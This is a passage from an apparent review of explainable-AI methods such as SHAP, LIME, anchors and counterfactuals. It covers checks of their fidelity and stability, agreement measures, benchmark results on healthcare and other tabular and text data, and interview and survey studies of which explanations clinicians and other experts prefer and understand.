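| LIME | R-squared near the case, and fitted value against the model's output | The linear surrogate misses a threshold or a combination of features | Low R-squared, or the output moves against the sign of a weight when that feature changes |
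| Counterfactual | Validity | The answer holds at one point only, or describes an impossible patient | A small further change brings the old output back, or two values contradict each other |
| Anchor | Precision, with coverage | The rule holds only among the sampled patients, or for almost nobody | Precision falls on another ward, or coverage is close to zero |
| Rules for the whole model | Agreement on new cases, separately for each output | The rules ignore the rare output | High overall agreement but low agreement on alerts |

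*Explainability in action*, a 2026 assessment described below, follows the same principle and gives each type of explanation its own measures. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) instead scored LIME, SHAP, anchors and LORE all on fidelity. SHAP fits no surrogate, so the researchers trained a classifier on the sum of its values and scored that. LIME then had higher fidelity than SHAP, especially on income data, but SHAP did better on faithfulness, which compares the numbers a method assigns to features with the change in output when those features are altered.

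### Four checks that every method can undergo

The following checks work for all the methods, provided the developer records what suits each type of explanation.

1. **Recompute with another random seed.** The case, the model and the settings stay the same, so any difference comes from the explanation method. This check comes first because the other checks need its result as a baseline.
2. **Change the case within measurement error.** The laboratory can supply the error for each blood value. The developer creates perhaps 20 versions of the patient within that error and explains each one.
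3. **Retrain on a resample.** The developer draws a new training set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, retrains the model and explains the same patient again.
4. **Compare with a known model.** The developer writes or trains a small model on the same features, explains it and compares the result with its actual workings.

| Explanation | What to record in the first three checks | What to record with the known model |
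|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME | Overlap of the top features, rank correlation, changes of sign | Share of the model's features that reach the top, and whether their signs are right |
| Counterfactuals | Share still valid, and share that alter the same features | Whether the changes cross the model's real thresholds |
| Anchors and other rules | Share of rules unchanged, and precision or agreement of the old rules | Whether the conditions match the model's own |

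A change in an explanation can be correct. If a second blood sample puts NT-proBNP at 1,990 instead of 2,050, the invented model drops the alert, and the explanation should change too. The developer should therefore report the results separately for versions that kept the output and versions that changed it. After retraining, a different explanation may also be correct, because the model itself may have changed.

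Counterfactuals also need to be recorded in a consistent way, either as a target value or as a change. For the invented patient, whose NT-proBNP is 2,600, "a value of 2,000" and "a reduction of 600" describe the same counterfactual. If measurement error puts the starting value anywhere between 2,340 and 2,860, the target of 2,000 stays valid across the whole range, but a reduction of 600 fails for any starting value above 2,600.

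When a counterfactual method is rerun with a new seed, the features it changes are more revealing than whether its counterfactuals are valid. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, Alalawi (2026) ran DiCE twice without a fixed seed to find what would move a patient the model had placed in the cirrhosis stage to the healthy class. One run mainly raised albumin and bilirubin. In the other, all four counterfactuals left both essentially unchanged and altered AST, GGT or other markers. Two doctors who each saw a different run would get very different impressions of what the output depended on.

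Rerunning these explanation methods takes little time. On Alalawi's data, a LIME explanation with 5,000 samples took about 0.07 seconds and a set of four DiCE counterfactuals about 0.22 seconds. Retraining takes longer, but the developer needs to do it only before deployment and after major updates.

A linear model is the easiest known model to test a method on, and a method that fails this test probably has bad settings. Passing is weak evidence that the method will work on forests, because their outputs jump at thresholds. A rule with an interaction, such as the invented model, is a harder test and closer to the models that need explaining.

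### Working out an overlap

The simplest measure of overlap comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They call it feature agreement, and it is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

$$\mathrm{FeatureAgreement}(E_a,E_b,k)=\frac{|\mathrm{top}(E_a,k)\cap\mathrm{top}(E_b,k)|}{k}$$

In Alalawi's random forest, for example, the five most important features according to SHAP were AST, GGT, CHE, BIL and ALP, all liver blood tests. For a patient with fibrosis, LIME's top five were AST, ALB, ALP, CHE and GGT. The lists share four of their five features, so their agreement is 4/5 = 0.8. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list, which gives 4/6 = 0.67, so figures from the two formulas are not comparable.

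The order agrees much less. Only AST has the same position in both lists. Among the four shared features, SHAP's order is AST, GGT, CHE, ALP and LIME's is AST, ALP, CHE, GGT. GGT and ALP each move by two places, and Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\,(0+4+0+4)}{4\times 15}=0.2$$

where *d* is the difference in rank and *n* the number of features. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

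Overlap also depends on the number of features available. The hepatitis data have 12, so two random lists of five would share about 2.1 features on average (25/12). An agreement of 0.4, or two shared features out of five, would then be no better than chance. With 30 features, chance agreement is only 0.17. A report should therefore give the number of features with every overlap.

### Results on healthcare tables

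*Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP, LIME and anchors on four public healthcare datasets. The model being explained was always a random forest, so differences between the methods could not come from the type of model. Score fidelity is 1 minus the average gap between the model's probability and the one the explanation implies. Decision fidelity is the share of cases in which the model and the explanation give the same class. The anchors in the table had a precision threshold of 0.95.

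| Dataset (rows) | LIME score fidelity | LIME decision fidelity | Anchor precision | Anchor coverage | LIME–SHAP rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean section (26,284) | 0.890 | 0.932 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Diabetic retinopathy (1,151) | 0.832 | 0.538 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Breast cancer (569) | 0.883 | 0.983 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Early diabetes (520) | 0.791 | 0.917 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.66 |

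SHAP's score fidelity was 1.000 on all four datasets. Qureshi and colleagues stress that this follows from how TreeExplainer works and doesn't show that SHAP outperformed LIME. LIME's scores are more interesting because its method doesn't fix them in advance. On the retinopathy data, the LIME surrogate chose the same class as the forest only slightly more than half the time. The forest itself was right for only 68% of test cases, so many of its probabilities were probably close to 0.5, where a small error in the surrogate is enough to change the class.

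Anchors performed poorly on the same dataset. The average rule had almost 14 conditions and covered about 1% of cases, so it described little beyond the individual patient. On the breast cancer data, a rule with about two conditions covered 22% of cases.

To test stability, Qureshi and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to each case and explained it again. SHAP's values changed by a total of 0.0002 to 0.013 per case, and LIME's weights by 0.042 to 0.067. Anchors' rules changed more visibly. At the 0.95 threshold, the features in the old and new rules differed by an average Jaccard distance of 0.40 to 0.72, where 0 means no change.

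These results favour SHAP, but the test was easy for it. A forest's output is flat between its split points, so tiny noise often leaves both the output and the SHAP values unchanged. LIME and the anchor search both draw random samples, so some of the change in their explanations may come from new samples rather than the noise. Recomputing the explanations without noise would show how much they change from sampling alone. The noise also had the same size for every encoded feature, regardless of clinical ranges. Applied to the invented patient's raw values, noise of that size would usually move NT-proBNP from 2,600 to between 2,599.98 and 2,600.02, a far smaller change than a repeat blood test would show.

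The fidelity, precision and coverage figures compare the explanation with the model, while the rank correlations in the last column compare LIME only with SHAP, not with the model. On the breast cancer data, LIME nearly always reproduced the class the forest predicted, but its feature order had little in common with SHAP's. A surrogate can reproduce a model's output well and still assign different importance to the features, especially when many of them are correlated.

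### Stability beyond random forests

In other comparisons, SHAP leads less consistently. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP generally more stable than LIME on random forests and support vector machines, with DiCE close to a random baseline. However, it scored DiCE as an attribution method, and an expert would not read a counterfactual that way. *ProfileXAI* (2025) found high fidelity but weaker robustness for SHAP and considered LIME the best compromise. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), SHAP and LIME both did badly on a neural network. On income data, their average robustness scores were 13.5% and 17.8%, against 85.0% for DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks. SHAP's good results with TreeExplainer are therefore weak evidence of how stable it will be on a neural network, where it has to approximate the values.

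Outside medicine, two studies compared explanation methods on card fraud detection. Raufi, Finnegan and Longo (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of SHAP, LIME, ANCHORS, and DICE*, used SHAP, LIME, anchors and DiCE to explain a neural network trained on 25,128 card transactions, applying all four to the same test set. The first three did better than DiCE on stability, separability and similarity. De Lima and Pisani (2026), in *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques*, got better results from SHAP than from LIME, although LIME was quicker once its explainer had been set up.

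Several measures in the four-method study share names with those in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018). In the 2018 paper, identity means that identical cases get identical explanations, separability that different cases get different ones, and stability that similar cases get similar ones. On 5,456 cases explained for a neural network, SHAP always satisfied identity and LIME never did, because LIME draws new samples for each run. SHAP violated stability in 2 cases and LIME in 26.

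These properties belong to the explanations themselves, but they do not measure fidelity. A program that assigned each record number a fixed, meaningless chart would satisfy identity and, if all the charts differed, separability. Separability is also an odd requirement for rules. An anchor that covers a quarter of all patients is useful because it gives many different patients the same explanation. DiCE's poor results are therefore a reason to run the seed and measurement-error checks on it, but not evidence that its counterfactuals are false.

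### Features against rules on text

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, conclude that feature-based explanations have higher fidelity than rule-based ones. They used 40,000 film reviews for training and 10,000 for testing, and explained the most accurate model, a support vector machine with a linear kernel that classified 86% of the test reviews correctly. They varied the vocabulary from 10 to 10,000 words and measured how often simple surrogates for the whole model gave the same class as the support vector machine.

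| Surrogate | Type | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | feature weights | 99–100% |
| Naive Bayes | feature weights | 86–90% |
| Decision tree | rules | 76–88% |
| BRCG, a learner of short rule sets | rules | 55–63% |

These figures do measure the explanation against the model, but the near-perfect agreement is unsurprising because the model and logistic regression both add up weighted words. By contrast, a tree with three splits reproduces the invented model's outputs exactly, while the linear surrogate with equal weighting has an R-squared of only 0.73. A surrogate works best when its form resembles the model's, so neither form has higher fidelity in general.

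The headline result also does not cover the local methods, because Cesarini and colleagues did not score LIME, SHAP or anchors on fidelity. They tested LIME and SHAP on faithfulness. With 1,000 words, LIME scored 0.91 and SHAP 0.78, but LIME's score was about zero with 10 words. They used different measures for anchors, so the study gives no reason to prefer SHAP to an anchor for a single patient.

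### The hepatitis study and what agreement means

Alalawi trained five types of model on blood tests from 615 people, most of them healthy donors, and measured how closely their explanations agreed. SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, with an average of 4.0 for the random forest and 2.5 for logistic regression. The rank correlations of the SHAP values were 0.92 to 0.96 among the three tree-based models and 0.52 to 0.57 between those models and the support vector machine.

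All of these figures measure agreement with another explanation, so none shows whether SHAP or LIME described a model correctly. Comparing model types also differs from retraining on a resample, because a forest and a support vector machine may use the same data in different ways, and accurate explanations should then differ. Part of the gap may also come from how the SHAP values were calculated, since the trees had exact values from TreeExplainer and the other two models had sampled estimates with 30 background points.

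SHAP and LIME both identified cholinesterase (CHE) as a marker of cirrhosis in the tree-based models. Alalawi finds this agreement informative because the two methods work differently. It is some evidence that the result is not an artifact of one method, but weaker evidence than two independent tests would provide, since both methods query the same model and correlated features can distort both.

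### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues studied how often explanations disagree and what people do about it. They interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods for one output, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most said two explanations disagreed if they differed in the top features, their order or their signs. Twenty-four said the numbers themselves were not comparable, because LIME gives the weights of a linear model while SHAP divides the model's output among the features.

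Experiments with six methods on four datasets confirmed that disagreement was common across several types of model. Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. An expert user is in an even weaker position because she usually sees only one chart, produced by a method that a developer chose.

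Explanations can disagree and still be correct. The SHAP charts for the standard background and for the heart-failure clinic rank NT-proBNP and creatinine differently, yet both are correct, and the counterfactuals treat the two features equally. A cardiologist can use all of them if she knows which comparison each one is based on.

The low overlap for logistic regression in the hepatitis study probably has a similar cause. LIME and SHAP should be relatively easy to reconcile on such a simple model, yet they agreed least there. The SHAP list averaged over all patients and disease stages, whereas each LIME list covered one patient and one stage, so the lists could easily differ even if both were correct.

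Other disagreements do reveal a fault. In the clinic, LIME gives NT-proBNP a weight of −0.30, whereas SHAP gives it +0.083. Rerunning the model with a lower NT-proBNP shows that LIME's sign is misleading.

A developer can usually tell the cases apart in three steps. First, she writes down what each explanation compares, including the background, the neighbourhood and whether the result is local or global. She then checks whether each method gives the same result across seeds, since a method whose results change between runs cannot reliably match another. If the explanations still conflict, she runs the model on altered cases for which they lead the reader to expect different outputs. This test is often possible when the explanations differ in sign, but may not be when they differ only in the size of the bars.

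Choosing the feature that most methods agree on is unreliable, because the methods can share a fault. Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes it a training objective, which lets developers adjust how much the methods disagree about a model. The resulting model may be easier to explain, but the agreement still has to be checked against the model's outputs.

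### When an explanation is informative

Even a faithful and stable explanation may reveal little about how the model treats other patients. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved a mathematical version of this concern in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. The same group later proposed explanation cards as a remedy.

They start with what the reader already knows: the model *f* belongs to some family of functions 𝓕, such as all decision trees. The reader then learns the output for one case, *x*₀, and receives an explanation 𝓔. Each piece of information rules out some of the candidates:

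$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}$$

The explanation is informative if the remaining candidates are less complex than before:

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}})<\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$$

Rad is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. An explanation that rules out a few functions has not narrowed down the model's behaviour in this sense if the remaining candidates can fit random labels as well as before.

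How far an explanation narrows down the possible models depends on which models the reader considers possible at the start. Suppose the reader knows that the invented model uses only the three yes-or-no conditions and outputs either an alert or no alert. The conditions give eight patient profiles, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. Knowing that this patient gets an alert leaves 128. The anchor "high NT-proBNP and high creatinine" and the counterfactual with a low NT-proBNP each fix the output for one more profile, so either one alone leaves at most 64. The three SHAP values with the standard background leave only the correct model. But if the model could also be a point score with any output, infinitely many models would produce the same SHAP chart.

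Real models belong to much larger families. Günther and colleagues proved the following results.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model can be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (the slope of the output at the case) | any differentiable function | a function with small slopes and little curvature |
| Counterfactual | any differentiable function | a function whose output changes no faster than a fixed rate |
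| SHAP | any decision tree | a decision tree of small depth |
| Anchor | any decision tree | a decision tree of small depth |

They treat LIME as an approximation of the gradient, and many of the negative results also apply to explanations that can be derived from the gradient.

Anchors help explain the negative results intuitively. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 allows the model to give a different output for 5% of the cases that meet its rule. These exceptions can occur in only a few places in a shallow tree, but they can occur anywhere in a tree of unlimited depth, including where the next patient lies. SHAP values are also averages, so a deep tree's output can change for a few patients without changing those averages if changes elsewhere compensate.

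This result concerns local explanations on tabular data, so it does not show that all explanations of complex models are useless. For example, it does not cover a surrogate for the whole model that someone has tested on new cases. It also covers every model in the family, including strange ones that training may rarely produce. A particular forest may behave well around a patient, but the explanation alone does not show that it does. A valid counterfactual also remains true despite the result.

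The consequences are more serious for anyone, such as an auditor or a regulator, who wants to generalise from one explanation. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations would satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU AI Act unless developers supplied more information. An auditor also cannot assume good faith, because whoever controls a model can make its explanations misleading.

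The developer can supply what is missing in two ways. The first is to show that the model is simple, for example by disclosing a limit on the depth of a decision tree. For a forest or a boosted model, limiting the depth of each tree is not enough, because hundreds of shallow trees can add up to a complicated function. The second is to extend the explanation from a single point to a region and verify that it holds throughout. For an alert, the developer would tell the cardiologist how far each blood value can change before the explanation stops being true.

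## Which explanations experts prefer and understand

An explanation can be faithful and stable but still mean little to the expert who reads it. Few studies have shown experts several methods side by side, and most of those involved only 10 to 15 people. The results in medicine are fairly consistent, with clinicians usually preferring feature attribution, most often as a SHAP chart. It is less clear whether they prefer SHAP itself or just charts.

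### Three explanations of one heart-failure alert

Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals: 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist. Eight of them had never used AI at work. They all saw the heart-failure prototype's prediction for the same patient, with a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals and an anchor written as text. The interviewers briefly introduced each explanation and varied the order. Their questions came from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which covers, for example, whether an explanation is understandable, detailed enough and useful. At the end, the participants ranked the three explanations.

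Haas and colleagues give the mean ranks and some of the counts, and the remaining counts in the table follow from them.

| Explanation | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Counterfactuals | 1 | 10 | 4 | 2.20 |
| Anchor | 2 | 3 | 10 | 2.53 |

Ten participants praised SHAP's bars and colours, and eight liked the quick overview. Ten said the chart agreed with their clinical judgement. One cardiologist, for example, had expected NT-proBNP to matter most. Some participants wanted the chart to show normal ranges and changes over time, because a steep rise can matter more than a single value.

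The counterfactuals appealed to participants who wanted to see how the risk would change with different blood values. Seven participants found the table of numbers too slow to read in daily practice. Four thought it would be good for teaching, and one suggested using it to introduce new users to the system.

The anchor named only two blood values. Six participants liked how quickly they could read it, but ten felt it added little to what they already knew. Some thought it would suit a discharge letter or a general practitioner. Four clinicians criticised the anchor for giving the risk only as a range from 67% to 100%, which does not help a doctor decide which patient to see first.

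These complaints are hard to fix because an anchor explains only why the model raises an alert, not how high the risk is, and a longer rule would cover fewer patients.

### How clinicians misread the explanations

SHAP was the most popular explanation, but it also initially confused the most participants. Seven were unsure what the SHAP values meant, six misread the counterfactuals and four had similar trouble with the anchor, such as not knowing where its thresholds came from. A short explanation of the axis and units cleared up the confusion about SHAP, so its high ranking applies to users who have had some guidance.

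The participants who misread the counterfactuals thought the rows showed one patient over time. A table for the invented patient shows how easily this can happen.

| | NT-proBNP | Creatinine | Sodium | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2,600 | 1.8 | 139 | alert |
| Scenario 1 | 1,800 | 1.8 | 139 | no alert |
| Scenario 2 | 2,600 | 1.4 | 139 | no alert |

A doctor who mistakes the rows for three successive blood tests would think that NT-proBNP fell and rose again while the kidneys recovered. Labels such as "if only NT-proBNP were 1,800" would prevent this mistake.

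Some participants also read the counterfactuals as treatment advice. One cardiologist said they showed which therapeutic paths to pursue. Another warned that a colleague might wrongly give a transfusion to raise the haemoglobin. The same cardiologist objected that a sodium of 155 was incompatible with life. Two cardiologists, each with more than 40 years' experience, had checked the explanations for plausibility before the interviews, so a review by one or two experts may not catch every problem. DiCE allows limits on each feature, which can exclude values that clinicians consider impossible.

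Nine participants also mistakenly felt that the SHAP chart indicated something about the prediction's accuracy, and eight felt this about the counterfactuals. A program computes both explanations from the model's outputs, without data on what happened to the patient, so it explains wrong predictions just as it does correct ones.

### Dutch clinicians and a table without medical meaning

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands from fields including general practice, oncology, radiology and surgery. Part of the interview compared a SHAP bar plot, a counterfactual and a set of weighted rules. The example was an invented dataset of 200 intensive care patients, with arbitrary values for features named X1 to X5 so that medical knowledge would not influence the answers.

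The weighted rules were themselves a readable model, not a post-hoc explanation. Each rule that applies to a patient adds its weight to one outcome, and the model predicts the outcome with the larger total. In the example, two rules with weights of 1.0 and 0.3 predicted survival and one with a weight of 0.7 predicted death, so the model predicted survival by 1.3 to 0.7.

The clinicians tended to prefer SHAP because they could take it in at a glance. But its simplicity made some of them suspicious, and one called it almost "not believable" for a complex decision. They found counterfactuals took longer to understand but gave more insight. One objection was that a counterfactual describes a different patient, one of endless others the program could have chosen. The rules resembled clinical reasoning and gave the clinicians something concrete to base a decision on, although two of the ten who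 commented thought a long list would be too complicated to use on the spot.

Without being prompted, about half the interviewees asked which data the developers had used, how large the sample was and how they had validated the model. Some also asked how certain each prediction was. None of the three explanations includes this information.

### Doctors who compared SHAP with decision trees

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), five infectious disease specialists and five emergency doctors reviewed predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to be in hospital. The cases were real and came from the hospital in Pavia where the doctors worked. SHAP and AraucanaXAI explained the same boosted-tree model. A third explanation came from a separate model, a Bayesian network, which represents the features and the outcome as a network of probabilities.

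Each doctor reviewed ten cases, and two doctors independently reviewed each of the 50 cases. They rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them decide, then chose the most suitable one.

| Group | Chose SHAP | Chose AraucanaXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease specialists | 72% | not given |
| Emergency doctors | 44% | 36% |
| Doctors with at least ten years' experience | 48% | 44% |

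SHAP was the first choice in 58 of the 100 reviews. The Bayesian network had the lowest ratings, which may reflect poor training as much as the method itself.

Two doctors who thought aloud while they worked each spent an average of about 17 seconds on a SHAP explanation and more than 30 seconds on an AraucanaXAI tree. The emergency doctor still liked the trees because they resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors follow in their heads. A method that takes longer to read can therefore suit doctors who have to decide quickly, if its form is familiar.

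Ratings of understanding and usefulness were generally correlated (more than 0.45 overall), but the correlation was weak (0.17) for emergency doctors who rated AraucanaXAI. How well these doctors said they understood the trees therefore didn't reliably predict whether they found them useful.

Pairs of doctors who reviewed the same case often rated its explanations differently. Bergomi and colleagues measured their agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. No pair reached 0.4, the study's threshold for moderate agreement, on any method. If a hospital asks one doctor to choose an explanation method for everyone, the choice may mostly reflect that doctor's own preference.

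### A larger study with nurses and physicians

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) recruited 39 nurses and physicians from two American health systems. The study used a neural network that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Participants saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual and an anchor, in random order, for each of five synthetic high-risk patients. The attributions came from Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, so the study is evidence about feature attribution in general but not about SHAP.

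After each explanation, the participants rated their agreement with several statements from −2 to +2. The table gives the averages.

| Statement | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

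Feature attribution did best on all three, but only by about 0.2 points on a scale that spans four. When participants rated each method again after all five cases, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Anchors then scored 0.82 for understanding, and feature attribution scored 0.85. Some of feature attribution's early lead may therefore disappear once users have practised with the other formats.

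The written comments favored feature attribution more strongly. Of the 24 comments on feature attribution, 15 were positive, compared with 4 of 23 on counterfactuals and 5 of 25 on anchors.

Brown and colleagues also asked the participants to list the five features that best indicated the patient's risk, and let them revise the list after each explanation. Feature attribution led to the most changes, 0.81 per explanation on average, compared with 0.68 for anchors and 0.54 for counterfactuals. This measure favours feature attribution, because an attribution already scores the features by importance and participants can copy from it.

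Physicians also rated explanations as more important than nurses did. Physicians' average rating rose from 1.50 to 1.89 during the study, while nurses' ratings stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suspect that explanations are less useful to nurses because more of their work follows set protocols. Only 39 of the 62 people who started the survey finished it, so the sample may lean towards people willing to spend time on explanations.

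### Legal experts and software researchers

Outside medicine, the advantage of feature attribution is less clear. In the study by State and colleagues, legal experts found explanations of credit decisions, including some from DiCE and LORE, hard to understand. However, they were judging the explanations against the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, so their judgement is only indirect evidence of what would help a loan officer decide about an application.

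Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026), in *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning*, compared LIME with SHAP on text. Their model identifies reports from software projects that describe architecture technical debt, meaning shortcuts in a system's structure that make later changes harder. Ten senior software researchers rated explanations of the model's outputs on eight qualities, using a five-point scale. The table shows four of these qualities.

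| Quality | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | 4.00 | 2.40 |
| Causality | 4.10 | 3.10 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.40 | 3.10 |
| Informativeness | 3.30 | 3.50 |

Five of the ten raters preferred LIME overall, four preferred SHAP and one liked them equally. The difference in informativeness amounts to two points in total, so a single person could have caused it. The difference in causality is larger but easy to misinterpret, because both methods show which words influenced the model, not what causes technical debt or even whether the report describes any. LIME's high causality score suggests that its display gave a stronger impression of cause and effect.

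### Do experts prefer the method or the chart?

The preferred method in each of these studies appeared as a chart, while most of its competitors appeared as tables, text or trees.

| Study | Shown as a chart | Shown in another format | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | SHAP | Counterfactuals (table), anchor (text) | SHAP |
| Röber and colleagues | SHAP | Counterfactual (table), weighted rules (list) | SHAP |
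| Bergomi and colleagues | SHAP | AraucanaXAI (tree), Bayesian network | SHAP |
| Sutoyo and colleagues | LIME | SHAP (coloured text) | LIME, narrowly |
| Brown and colleagues | Feature attribution, counterfactual | Anchor (text) | Feature attribution, by small margins |

In the software study, LIME rather than SHAP used the bar chart, and experts found LIME much more accessible. One expert thought the SHAP plot would confuse people without machine learning expertise, but found that its highlighted text gave better insight into the model's decisions.

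Brown and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of the explanation method from that of its format, because they drew both the attributions and the counterfactuals on graphs of the patient's measurements. Feature attribution still led, but only slightly. SHAP's lead was much larger in the heart-failure interviews, where the counterfactuals were a table of numbers. This suggests that SHAP is popular partly because of its chart, although the two studies also differed in their models, participants and attribution methods.

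The explanations also differed in how much information they contained. The heart-failure anchor mentioned two blood values, while participants described the SHAP chart as covering many factors. In Brown and colleagues' study, each attribution showed five to seven features and each counterfactual three to five. Participants who called an explanation incomplete may have been reacting to its length.

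Showing experts the same content in two formats would settle much of this, but none of the five studies did so. For the invented patient, the SHAP values could be written as "NT-proBNP added 0.417 to the output, creatinine added 0.292 and sodium subtracted 0.083." The counterfactuals could be drawn as a chart with one bar per blood value and a mark where the alert would disappear. If experts then preferred the counterfactuals, the earlier rankings would have largely reflected format.

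### Familiarity and agreement with prior beliefs

Two of the Dutch clinicians said they already knew SHAP-style charts and might be biased towards them. SHAP is so common in medical publications that many other clinicians will have seen it too. Bar charts are also familiar from other clinical displays, while few people are used to seeing counterfactual tables there. Familiarity is an advantage in a busy clinic, but training can also make clinicians familiar with other methods.

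Clinicians may also approve of an explanation because it confirms what they already believed. Ten of the 15 heart-failure professionals said that the SHAP chart matched their own view. They would probably have approved just as much of a faulty method that also ranked NT-proBNP first. Röber and colleagues warn that simple explanations can strengthen this confirmation bias by hiding details that would raise doubts.

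Agreement with prior beliefs cannot fully explain SHAP's popularity. The clinicians in the Dutch example tended to prefer the SHAP chart even though the features had no medical meaning, so they had no expectations for it to confirm. Agreement also did not make the anchor more popular in the heart-failure study, where several participants saw little use in it because they already considered its two blood values important.

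To test how much experts favour explanations that match their expectations, researchers could show them two explanations of a model that relies on an odd feature, such as a hospital's record number. One would faithfully report that feature, and the other would unfaithfully list sensible blood values. Experts who chose the unfaithful explanation would be judging plausibility rather than fidelity. Even a well-founded preference would not show that the explanation improves decisions. The doctors in Pavia agreed with 86% of the predictions they saw, although half of those predictions were wrong.

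### Small samples and few cases

Each specialty in the Pavia study had only five doctors, who made ten choices each, so a doctor who always chose SHAP would contribute 20 percentage points to the group's total. One or two doctors with strong preferences could account for the gap between 72% for infectious disease specialists and 44% for emergency doctors.

The heart-failure participants saw only one case, a high-risk patient for whom the explanations gave clinically sensible reasons. They might have ranked the methods differently for a borderline patient, whose anchor can be very long, or for a patient whose SHAP chart splits the credit between creatinine and eGFR. Haas and colleagues recommend that future studies use several cases, including unusual ones.

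The participants were also not a random sample of their professions. Haas and colleagues recruited through professional networks and referrals, which may have attracted people interested in digital medicine. Röber and colleagues recruited through networking and word of mouth, and expected people with strong opinions about explainable AI to be more likely to take part.

These weaknesses are common in the field. Brown and colleagues describe their 39 participants as one of the largest groups of clinicians in any study of explanations. Röber and colleagues cite a review of 512 articles on explainable AI. Almost 60% of the articles contained no evaluation, and only 8% contained a qualitative evaluation with domain experts. In a 2025 survey of clinical studies cited by Haas and colleagues, Gambetti and colleagues link such limits to the considerable resources needed to have experts perform realistic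 tasks.

The evidence from medical imaging is broader but also mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, covers 18 studies in which clinicians compared several methods, and clinicians had a clear preference in 14 of them. In the largest user study, clinicians preferred counterfactuals to LIME by a wide margin. Both methods can produce pictures for medical images, so counterfactuals may work better as pictures than as tables of numbers. Radiologists in another study rated every method poorly for prostate scans.

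The review also mentions a comparison in which SHAP was the favourite in 58% of cases. This exactly matches the overall figure from Pavia, so the comparison is probably the same study and should not count as further support. The review found that clinicians considered explanations useful in 20 of 22 assessments. When nearly every explanation is rated favourably, a developer cannot choose between methods by showing experts one method alone and asking whether they like it.

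### SHAP first, with other explanations on request

Eight of the 15 heart-failure professionals wanted to combine methods. One cardiologist suggested showing SHAP by default and letting the doctor click through to the counterfactuals for more detail. Haas and colleagues adopt this layered design. SHAP gives a quick overview for routine checks, counterfactuals are available when a prediction seems doubtful or the stakes are high, and anchors provide simple thresholds where useful.

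Brown and colleagues found similar interest in combining explanations, though not from a majority. Eighteen of their 39 participants wanted several types together, and seven of those 18 wanted all three. Most participants also preferred short explanations. Thirty of 39 preferred an attribution with only the top few features, and 32 of 38 preferred a rule with only the main conditions. A short first screen with optional detail would suit these participants better than three full explanations at once.

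For the invented patient, the first screen could show the three SHAP bars, the comparison group and the normal range for each value. The user could click to see the counterfactuals, with their thresholds and a note that the creatinine counterfactual depends on a normal sodium level. A separate click could show the rule "high NT-proBNP and high creatinine means alert", with a reminder that other combinations also lead to an alert.

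The screen also has to show why SHAP ranks NT-proBNP above creatinine while the counterfactuals treat the two equally. Haas and colleagues have not tested the layered design and acknowledge that several explanations could overload doctors, slow them down or reduce their trust by appearing to conflict. They propose experiments comparing one explanation, several and none. Another risk is that busy doctors will rarely open the second layer and so miss the thresholds and combinations that the SHAP chart leaves out.

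## Whether explanations improve experts' decisions

Experts can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. To test whether it helps, researchers have to compare experts who see the advice and its explanation with experts who see only the advice. Without the second group, researchers may attribute an improvement to the explanation when it came from the advice.

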